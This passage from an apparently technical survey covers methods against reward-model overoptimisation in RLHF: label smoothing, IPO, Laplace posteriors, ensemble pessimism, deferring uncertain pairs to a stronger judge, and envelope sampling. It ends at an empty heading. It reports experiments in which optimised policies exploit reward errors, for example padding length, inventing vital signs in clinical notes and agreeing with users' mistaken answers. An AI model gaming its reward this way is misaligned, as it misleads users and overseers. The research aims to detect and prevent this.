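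Label smoothing treats all comparisons alike, whereas Zhu and colleagues wanted to soften the poorly supported ones most. After each pass through the data, their method replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the reward model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × predicted probability.

When a pair has many comparisons, the scores change faster than the labels and settle near the observed frequencies. When it has few, the label moves towards 50% before the scores have changed much, so the difference between the two scores stays near zero.

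They tested this on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels. Reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes under ordinary training, but kept improving under the new method. Policies trained against the ordinary reward models overoptimised within a few thousand steps. Policies trained against the new method's reward models kept scoring higher on the 6-billion-parameter model as training continued.

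The theory behind the method is less reassuring than these results. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process has only one resting point, where the margin is zero and the label is 50%, so running it long enough erases what the model learned from even the well-supported comparisons. Their guarantee covers a period before that happens and requires the labels to change slowly, but the language-model experiments used a fast setting, b = 0.7. They also restored the best version of the model at the end of each pass, so the method still depended on stopping at the right time.

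Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose as a replacement for DPO, gives each comparison a fixed target instead. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short of it. In DPO, β × h is the margin between the two responses, so IPO's target is equivalent to a margin of exactly one half for each comparison. Suppose the original policy is equally likely to produce either of two responses, and one of them always wins. After DPO, the policy produces the winner 100% of the time at any β. After IPO, it does so 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 0.1, so the KL penalty has an effect again. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a handful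 of possible responses, but others have since applied it to language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses it because DPO's implied reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL term.

Sometimes a comparison ought to overturn a policy's strong initial tendency, and a fixed target that limits every comparison equally can prevent it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to produce the rejected response. With β at 0.1, this happens when the original policy was more than about 150 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one.

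Hong and colleagues, whose four kinds of test the previous section described, add a penalty on the average score in each training batch:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

They trace overoptimisation to a growing spread in the size of the network's final internal representations, from which it computes the score. In their experiments, a larger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true preferences. Reward models with the penalty matched its preferences most closely in all four kinds of test. A loss designed to widen margins further did worse than the ordinary loss, as they had predicted.

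However, their explanation of the penalty doesn't match their definition of it. They say it pushes each score back in proportion to its own size, which would limit outliers. But the derivative of the penalty they define is the same for every response in the batch and proportional to the batch average. The penalty therefore has no direct effect on the difference between two scores, so any narrowing of the margins must be indirect.

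The results on real preference data were mixed. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that grades pairs by difficulty, the strongest penalty raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues argue that the hard pairs matter more, because accuracy on them correlates best with the quality of the resulting policy. A policy trained against a model with a milder penalty wrote responses about 40% shorter than one trained against the ordinary model, but its win rate in a test that corrects for length rose only from 8.4% to 9.0%. The penalty therefore removed much unnecessary length without improving the answers much.

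*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) constrains the internal representations more directly. It adds a text-generation loss to the Bradley–Terry loss, so the network has to keep representations that are useful for generating text as well as for scoring. By 2025 this method and label smoothing had become standard baselines, as in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025). *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) compared several public reward models. One trained with the added text-generation loss averaged 68.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary one. It was better on code but worse on chat and safety. Public models differ in more than their loss, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method.

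The limits on scores and labels all address the size of the margin, but none of them determines which feature should get credit for it. In the worked example, with both weights starting at zero, label smoothing with ε at 0.1 gives accuracy and length a weight of 1.1 each, and a target margin of one half gives them 0.25 each, so length still gets as much credit as accuracy. These methods would hold back a rare feature, but almost every comparison includes a difference in length. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their account concerns random variation in the choices, and that bias may also contribute to overoptimisation.

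### Keeping every reward function that fits

A posterior can represent the uncertainty about credit, because it keeps many reward functions in play instead of selecting one. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which is about matching users with language models, gives the updating rule for a finite list of hypotheses about what a user wants:

new belief in a hypothesis ∝ probability it gave to the observed choice × old belief.

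The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to sum to one. Three sets of weights from the worked example each begin with a probability of one third: 5 on accuracy and 0 on length, 0 and 5, and 8 and −3. All three give the annotator's choice a margin of 5, so the comparison multiplies each probability by the same number, and rescaling returns them to one third. A comparison changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if their predictions for it differ. The second pair from the previous section, in which the winner was more accurate but two units shorter, gives margins of 5, −10 and 14. After this comparison, the length-only hypothesis drops to about 0.002%, and the other two share the rest almost equally.

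The methods behind today's Bayesian reward models are about twenty years old. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied Gaussian processes to preferences in 2005. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, under which similar items probably have similar scores. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* uses a version in which the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2ω² + V_A + V_B − 2C_AB) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays much the same role as σ. The μ's are the average scores, ω² is the noise in each judgement, V_A and V_B are the variances of the two scores, and C_AB is their covariance, which measures how much the two errors vary together. The more uncertain the difference between the scores, the closer the prediction is to 50%. Two similar responses share most of their uncertainty, and the covariance term removes this shared part from the uncertainty of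 the difference.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and their version produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best guess. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It combines a normal prior on the reward's weights with a Bradley–Terry model of the expert's preferences. A wide posterior indicates that many reward functions are consistent with the behaviour. The next steps are to test whether the posterior is trustworthy and whether a policy trained on the inferred reward behaves as intended.

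### The Laplace approximation

An exact posterior is rarely practical for a neural network. The Laplace approximation, which is the most common substitute apart from ensembles of several reward models, replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a software framework for comparing such methods, describes the version for a linear reward head. A language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, its features, and the head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

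r = wᵀz.

The weights have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. In the worked example λ is 1, and z contains just accuracy and length. For each comparison, let Δ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, so that the margin is wᵀΔ. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is then

L(w) = −Σ log σ(wᵀΔ) + (λ/2) |w|²,

where the sum runs over all comparisons. This is the familiar loss plus the penalty from the prior. The weights ŵ that minimise it are the most probable ones.

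The next step is to measure how sharply L curves around its minimum. If L rises steeply as the weights move away from ŵ in some direction, the data rule out large changes in that direction. If it rises slowly, they do not. The second derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is p(1 − p), where p = σ(m). Applying the chain rule to each comparison and adding the contribution of the prior gives the curvature matrix

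H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and ΔΔᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in Δ.

The slope of L is zero at ŵ, so close to that point

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

This is the negative logarithm of a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The reward is a weighted sum of normally distributed quantities, so it is normally distributed too, and its standard deviation is

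uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Replacing z with the difference between the two responses' features gives the uncertainty of a margin instead. The calculation does not change the ordinary training procedure. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, add it to a trained reward model whose head has about 512 parameters, so H has only about 512 rows and columns.

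### How the posterior narrows

Each comparison adds a term to H that increases the curvature along Δ, the direction in which the two responses differed, and adds none at right angles to it. The size of the term depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model gives even odds and less than 0.01 when the margin is 5, so a choice that the model already predicted with confidence adds little.

In the worked example, Δ is (1, 1) and p is 0.66, so p(1 − p) is 0.22 and

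H = [1.22, 0.22; 0.22, 1.22],

with the semicolon separating the two rows. Before the comparison, the variance was 1 in every direction. Along the direction that raises both weights together, the curvature is now 1 + 2 × 0.22 = 1.45, and the variance is 1/1.45, or 0.69. Along the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, the comparison added no curvature, so the variance is still 1. Each weight has a variance halfway between, 0.85. The length weight is therefore 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.92.

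The approximation is reasonably accurate even here. It gives a variance of 0.69 and an average length weight of 0.34, while numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 0.74 and 0.36. Both methods give a variance of exactly 1 in the opposing direction.

The table shows how different data would change these figures. The third row uses the 100 annotators from the first section, who split 73 to 27, and the last row adds the second pair to the original one.

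| Data | Length weight and its standard deviation | Variance, both weights rising together | Variance, one weight rising and the other falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ± 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One comparison | 0.34 ± 0.92 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 100 judgements of the same pair | 0.49 ± 0.72 | 0.02 | 1 |
| One comparison plus the second pair | −0.16 ± 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

A hundred judgements of one pair leave the length weight about as uncertain as two judgements of different pairs.

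H also determines how far a new comparison should move the weights, which is approximately

change in ŵ = H⁻¹Δ × (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model had given to the choice that the annotator made. The first comparison in the worked example raises the margin from 0 to 0.67. After 100 judgements, one more in favour of the same response raises it by only 0.013. This is a different kind of gradual updating from Zhu and colleagues' method, which holds back rarely compared responses. A Bayesian learner lets the first comparison in a new direction have a large effect, while recording that the result is still very uncertain.

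A developer can store ŵ and H and update both as each comparison arrives, but the result is only approximate unless the old comparisons are revisited. This is because p(1 − p) depends on the current weights, so each new comparison slightly changes the terms from all the earlier ones. *RewardUQ* follows an earlier shortcut and drops the factor p(1 − p), so each comparison adds ΔΔᵀ to a running total. This is quick, but it counts every comparison at least four times too heavily relative to the prior. In the worked example, the variance along the compared direction would fall to 0.33 instead of 0.69. Developers can partly compensate by adjusting the prior or widening the intervals.

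The posterior also depends on the prior's assumptions. Halving the unit of length, as in the first section, raises the length weight to 0.94 per original unit and its standard deviation to 1.6. The probability that the weight is positive rises from 64% to 72%. A developer still has to choose such assumptions, although a posterior makes them explicit.

### From two weights to a network

A posterior over the final layer treats the features as known. This is a serious limitation, because the features may already combine qualities that the comparisons failed to separate. Suppose the language model in the worked example supplied a single feature, equal to accuracy plus length. After the 100 judgements, its weight would be 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a unit of extra length would appear to be worth 0.49 ± 0.11. The model with separate features gave 0.49 ± 0.72 from the same data.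 The single-feature posterior is narrower because it cannot represent uncertainty about how the value is split between accuracy and length.

One response is to include more of the network in the posterior. Some researchers apply the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that let developers adjust every layer of a language model without retraining all of it. The posterior then covers some changes to the features as well as the final layer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead breaks each response into non-negative factors. It uses one distribution over those factors to represent ambiguity in people's preferences and another over the final weights to represent epistemic uncertainty.

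Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a posterior over a small number of directions in which the whole network can change. A covariance matrix for the full network has as many entries as the square of its parameter count, but one for 200 directions has only 40,000. They first train the network on a small set of comparisons, recording its weights along the way, and choose the directions in which the weights moved most. They then update the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a method used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. For each comparison, the filter approximates the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line at the current estimate. It then shifts the estimate according to how surprising the choice was and how uncertain the estimate had been, without revisiting earlier comparisons.

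In 12 simulated robotics and navigation tasks with 60 comparisons each, the method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four alternatives, including an ensemble. It ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative. Policies trained on its rewards did about as well as those trained on the other methods' rewards. But when the comparisons came from many different people, none of the methods predicted them well. The networks in the main experiments had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built on large language models.

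The worked example suggests another problem with choosing the directions this way. Training from zero moves the weights only along (1, 1), so a posterior confined to that direction would leave out (1, -1), the only direction the comparison did not constrain at all. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which do not depend on the path of training. With enough of them, random directions did at least as well as the learned ones.

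### Posteriors from examples in the prompt

Hong, Tang and Wang train a reward model that updates without changing its weights at all. Its prompt contains several example comparisons, and it applies the preference they show to a new pair. For each pair, it outputs a distribution over the probability q that the chosen response wins. This is a Beta distribution, the standard choice for an unknown probability. Its mean is the usual σ of the margin, and a second output determines how concentrated it is. With N examples in the prompt, the training loss is

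−(average of log q) + (λ/N) × KL(Beta distribution, uniform distribution).

The first term rewards confidence in the recorded choice. The second pulls the distribution towards the uniform one, under which every value of q is equally likely, and the pull weakens as the number of examples grows. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the loss for a single pair is lowest when the mean is

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

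The best mean is always below 1, so the margin has a finite best value. If N/λ is 1, the best mean is 2/3, the textbook estimate after one success in one trial. The experiments mainly used λ = 0.1. With one example in the prompt, this makes the best mean 92%, as if ten annotators had made the same choice. With 16 examples it is 99.4%, as if 160 annotators had. The loss therefore prevents infinite margins but still allows far more confidence than one label justifies.

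The new model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, slightly above the 70.2% of an ordinary reward model. It could also adopt unfamiliar preferences, following examples that favoured harmful or dishonest responses up to 89% of the time. This is evidence that it learns from the examples, but it also means that whoever supplies them can reverse its judgements.

Another experiment reversed a fraction of the examples and measured how closely the model's choices on new pairs matched that fraction. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for an in-context model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and 0.25 for one with a Beta distribution but no pull towards uniformity. Adding the pull to the Beta model reduced the error to 0.10. The improvement came from restraining the update; representing the answer as a distribution was not enough by itself.

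Hong, Tang and Wang also trained a policy on mathematics problems, using the margin-related score multiplied by the model's confidence as the reward. The policy solved 53.8% of a 500-problem test, compared with 51.4% using an ordinary reward model and 50.4% using a program that checked the answers. Sampling error on this test is about two percentage points, so the advantage may be due to chance. With λ at 0.5, the policy solved 50.2%.

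### From a posterior to a policy

In the worked example, if one of two equally accurate responses is ten units longer, its margin is 3.4, and the most probable weights predict that 97% of annotators would choose it. But the standard deviation of that margin is 9.2, and averaging over the whole posterior lowers the prediction to 64%. Making the response even longer cannot raise the prediction above 64%, because the posterior gives a 36% chance that the weight on length is negative.

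However, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning normally use the average score rather than this probability. The longer response's average score is still 3.4 higher, so optimisation favours length just as strongly as it did without a posterior. The uncertainty protects the policy only if the developer builds it into the reward, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation.

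## The view that uncertain rewards should be discounted

A developer can accept that the reward model is imperfect and train the policy to be cautious where reward estimates are uncertain. The usual method, called pessimism, is to train the policy on a low plausible estimate of each response's reward instead of the average estimate. The argument for pessimism is that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. If the reward model overrates a strange response, optimisation will train the policy to produce it. When the model underrates a response, the policy only fails to learn that response, and there may be other good ones.

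### Combining an ensemble

An ensemble is the simplest source of low estimates, because its members give different scores to the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining those scores:

mean: average score

worst case: lowest score

uncertainty-weighted: average score − λ × variance of the scores

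Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five reward models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2. The worst-case rule gives it 1, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 0, because the variance is 4. If the 6 is a mistake, the second response is better, and only the last two rules pick it.

Averaging divides one model's error by five but does not limit it, so the policy can still gain by finding responses that this model overrates even more. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but no rule helps with an error that all the members share.

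Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Each of their main ensembles had five reward models of 44 million parameters. All five trained on the same 46,000 comparisons and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In one version, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators.

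In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation. Averaging the ensemble's rewards led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but it still beat a single model, so some of the improvement came from combining models rather than from discounting uncertain rewards.

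Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered response quality. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. A policy trained on the mean therefore moves towards responses on which the models disagree.

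These results may overstate the benefit of ensembles. Each member trained for five passes through the data, and Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary reward models begin to overfit after one or two. A single model trained for one pass might have been a stronger baseline.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five separate reward models need five times the memory of one, so a developer with a fixed amount of memory has to make each of them smaller. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble whose members share almost the whole network. Three linear heads take the same internal features as input, and the policy trains on the lowest of their three scores. In a test with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the shared ensemble did about as well as three separate models and needed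 one pass through the comparisons instead of their three.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without an ensemble. They estimate uncertainty from the last layer of a single trained reward model. If z is the list of features that the last layer receives for a response, then

uncertainty = b × √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where M = λI + Σ zzᵀ.

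The sum runs over every response in the training data, chosen or rejected. Here b is a constant, and λ is a small number that makes M invertible. The uncertainty is low when a response's features resemble those in the data. M⁻¹ has to be computed only once, so each response requires little extra computation.

The formula looks like the Laplace posterior, but it adds up the features of individual responses, while the Laplace posterior adds up the feature differences within pairs. This can make it overconfident. If both responses in every pair were equally long, the comparisons would contain no information about the weight on length, but length would still count as well covered under M.

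In an experiment with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, this measure generally rose as a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores drifted away from the gold scores. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, of similar total size, tracked the drift less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts. Policies trained with a penalty based on the new measure also beat policies trained without one. GPT-4 and human judges preferred the penalised policies' responses by 33.5% to 27% on Anthropic's dialogue data and by 50% to 30% on the summaries; the rest were ties.

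### A single formula for the discount

The rules for combining an ensemble began as heuristics and don't determine how large λ should be. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one principle. They replace the single score with a probability distribution p over each response's reward and ask which single number the policy should train on.

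They imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays a price of β × KL(Q, p) for doing so. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each possible reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards. The cost to the adversary plus the average reward under this choice gives the effective reward:

effective reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β) under p).

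If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). The other two rules are limiting cases. As β grows, the adversary makes smaller changes, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty on change vanishes, and the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble.

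In the worked example, each weight was 0.49 ± 0.72 after the 100 judgements of one pair, although their sum was known quite precisely. The table shows the effect of the discount by applying the formula with β = 1 to four responses, each scored relative to a baseline response to the same prompt.

| Difference from the baseline | Average margin | Standard deviation | Discounted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
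| One unit more accurate and one unit longer | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| One unit longer | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Ten units longer | 4.9 | 7.2 | −21 |
| Two units more accurate | 0.97 | 1.43 | −0.05 |

The discount moves the response that is ten units longer from a clear first place to last, because the average margin grows in proportion to the extra length while the variance grows with the square of that length. The discounted margin is highest at about 0.95 extra units of length and turns negative at about 1.9. The last row shows a drawback of discounting: a response that is two units more accurate, but not longer, falls slightly below the baseline because the data do not show that accuracy was what the annotators liked.

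The derivation does not prove that pessimism is correct. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian argument about the same policy gives the same formula with the sign of the variance term reversed, μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward. Which formula to use depends on whether the developer is worried about the policy exploiting errors. They also use the same β for the adversary's penalty and the KL penalty on the policy, which they say is for simplicity.

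That choice has a large effect in practice. In one experiment, Coste and colleagues combined a λ of 0.1 with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula would require a λ of 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether the formula's value works better.

The normal approximation can also penalise uncertainty far too heavily in a small ensemble. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the exact formula with β = 1 gives 1.22. The normal version gives −0.5, which is lower than any member's score, because an unusually high score increases the variance, and therefore the penalty, as much as an unusually low one. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, since a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance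 has a typical error of about 71% when estimated from five members.

Other methods apply the discount at a different stage. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, alternating between improving a policy against it and adjusting its scores in response. In principle, the final policy can then maximise the reward without a KL penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead gives uncertain scores less influence on each policy update. It reports less exploitation of the reward model on three datasets than with a standard method.

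### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism has a theoretical advantage that explains much of its appeal. Suppose that the pessimistic score of a response is never higher than its true reward, and that policy P has the highest average pessimistic score of any policy. Take any other policy Q as a standard of comparison:

true reward of P ≥ pessimistic score of P ≥ pessimistic score of Q = true reward of Q − average discount on Q's responses.

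So P can fall short of Q by at most the average discount on Q's own responses. The reward model's uncertainty about responses that Q never produces does not affect this bound. A policy that maximises the ordinary score has no such bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves a similar bound for best-of-n sampling, which depends on how well the data cover the best responses.

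The usefulness of the guarantee depends on that coverage. In the worked example, P is sure to do nearly as well as a policy whose responses are one unit more accurate and one unit longer, because the discount on those responses is only 0.02. The guarantee is much weaker against a policy whose responses are more accurate without being longer, which the developer would probably prefer.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, bring this guarantee to DPO. They measure coverage by

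C = Σ π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x),

averaged over prompts, where π is the policy used for comparison and π_data is the process that produced the responses in the data. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, which appear in the data 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% of the time. C is about 2 for a policy that always gives the first response and 100 for one that always gives the third. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the worst C of any policy, here 100, while a pessimistic method needs only the C of a good policy.

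Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO required knowing π_data or a policy close to it. Developers often know neither, because public datasets contain responses from several language models, including proprietary ones. Barla and colleagues avoid the problem with an ensemble. They split the comparisons into separate subsets and train a small adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. After adjusting the members to a common scale, they give each response the lowest probability that any member assigns to it.

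They prove that the shortfall against a comparison policy is at most proportional to

√(C × e^R × X × A² / N),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where R is the range of the true reward, X the number of prompts, A the number of possible responses and N the number of comparisons. The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate item with no shared features. For language, A is astronomically large, so the bound says nothing useful about the number of comparisons a real model needs. Barla and colleagues call an extension beyond this setting the most important open question.

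The method nevertheless worked on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while the ensemble's rose and levelled off. At its best, the ensemble won 76.1% of the time with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. Two or three members were enough, and adding more could worsen results because each member then had fewer comparisons to learn from.

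These experiments used a shortcut that combines the members one token at a time, whereas the proof concerns whole responses. Developers also cannot easily start another stage of training from the result, because the output comes from several models together.

### The price of caution

Pessimism lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses, including good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make this objection in *From Curiosity to Caution* to methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original policy, because these methods penalise all unusual responses, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

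An alternative gives each response its own penalty. A small network is trained on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error, which is larger for unusual responses, becomes the penalty. The method was tested on grade-school mathematics problems, using best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter language model. Selection by the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy but fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples.

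However, nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3% at 512 samples. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model alone ended at 1.7%, the combination at 11.0% and the penalty alone at 22.1%. The penalty favours typical responses, which helped here partly because correct answers tended to follow the requested format. It would work poorly on tasks where the best response is unusual.

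Larger predictor networks reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but gave slightly worse results, because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. The uncertainty penalty then no longer separated these responses from familiar ones.

Zhang and colleagues find a different source of excessive caution. Penalising each response separately means assuming the worst about each one, even when those assumptions contradict one another. In the worked example, a longer response is penalised as if length were worth little, and a more accurate response is penalised as if accuracy were worth little. Both cannot be true, because the 100 judgements fix the sum of the two weights.

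Zhang and colleagues' method looks for the single set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. Suppose that half of a policy's responses are two units more accurate than the baseline and the other half two units longer. With β = 1, penalising each response separately gives each half a margin of −0.05. But the policy's average response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, so its average margin is 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.22, and it needs almost no discount.

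They also subtract the reward of reference responses, such as good answers from people, using the same weights. In their tests, the full method beat separate penalties by 36% to 24.5% on dialogue and by 67% to 30% on summaries. On summaries, it also beat a version without reference responses by 74% to 17%, so the reference responses may account for much of the improvement. They don't account for all of it, because the method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same references by 55% to 39%.

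### Asking a better judge

A developer can avoid marking down good but unfamiliar responses by getting a second opinion on them. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate language model, and let a fast model with 8 billion parameters judge the rest.

The fast model judges pairs instead of scoring single responses because, Xu and colleagues argue, the uncertainty of a single score has no clear meaning when the training data are comparisons. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how its responses compare, so two members of an ensemble can give very different scores while predicting the same preferences. This also affects the worst-case rule. If one member's scores are all 10 lower than the others', it always supplies the minimum, and the ensemble is no more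 conservative than that one model. Developers who use the rule have to put the members on a common scale first.

The table gives the results on RM-Bench, where many pairs set style against substance. In the random version, the judge received the same number of pairs, chosen without regard to uncertainty.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent | Time, random pairs sent |
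|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

Uncertain pairs took the judge longer, so the advantage is smaller at equal time than at equal numbers of pairs. At 2,200 seconds, it is about 2 percentage points instead of 3. On the easier RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, close to the judge's own 92.3%.

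The effect on policies was modest. Sending 18% of pairs to the judge during reinforcement learning raised the policy's win rate on a set of difficult prompts from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random. Deferral also depends on the fast model's uncertainty estimates, since pairs that it scores wrongly but confidently are not sent to the judge.

In envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, the developer looks for the judge's mistakes before the policy can exploit them. The developer starts with a cheap judge and a small budget for expert labels, chooses some responses for experts to label, corrects the judge and then trains the policy against it. Labelling typical responses from the current policy often fails, because the judge's worst errors may be on responses that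 this policy rarely produces but an optimised policy would produce often.

The method considers every reward function within a certain distance of the judge's. For each response, it finds the highest probability that a policy optimised for any of these reward functions would assign to that response. It then rescales these probabilities to sum to one, which gives the envelope, the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label. In practice, the developer can sample from a policy optimised against the uncorrected judge and keep rarer responses more often.

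Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall is at most

(1/(2β)) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's remaining error.

The coverage factor is large if training might produce a policy that often gives responses the developer was unlikely to label. The envelope minimises the worst case of this factor. The proof assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge's, an assumption that a developer usually cannot check.

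The method was tested on clinical notes written by a 4-billion-parameter model. The judge rewarded complete documentation, and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model labelled eight notes, and another rewrote the judge's instructions using the labels. When the eight notes were typical, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. Average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 in the first case and rose to 0.658 in the second, so the method mainly prevented training from making the notes worse.

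In a second test, a judge rewarded a model for agreeing with users' mistaken answers to trivia questions. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation against this judge and 37.7% afterwards. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error above 33%, while 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model. The test allowed only two answers to each question and calculated the optimised policy exactly, so it isolates the effect of which answers are labelled but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

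## The view that better-chosen comparisons are the remedy

Discounting uncertain rewards makes a policy cautious where the comparisons don't show which response is better. Other researchers would rather collect the missing comparisons. They attribute overgeneralisation to gaps in the data. On this view, a reward model scores longer responses higher because nobody compared a longer, worse response with a shorter, better one.

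In the worked example, one more comparison is enough to shift all the weight to either accuracy or length. After the first comparison, each has a weight of 0.34. Suppose an annotator then compares two responses, one of which is a unit more accurate and a unit shorter than the other. The margin is 0.34 − 0.34 = 0, so the model gives even odds. If the annotator prefers the more accurate, shorter response, the weights become about 0.67 for accuracy and 0 for length. If the annotator prefers the longer one, they become about 0 and 0.67.

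### Connectivity

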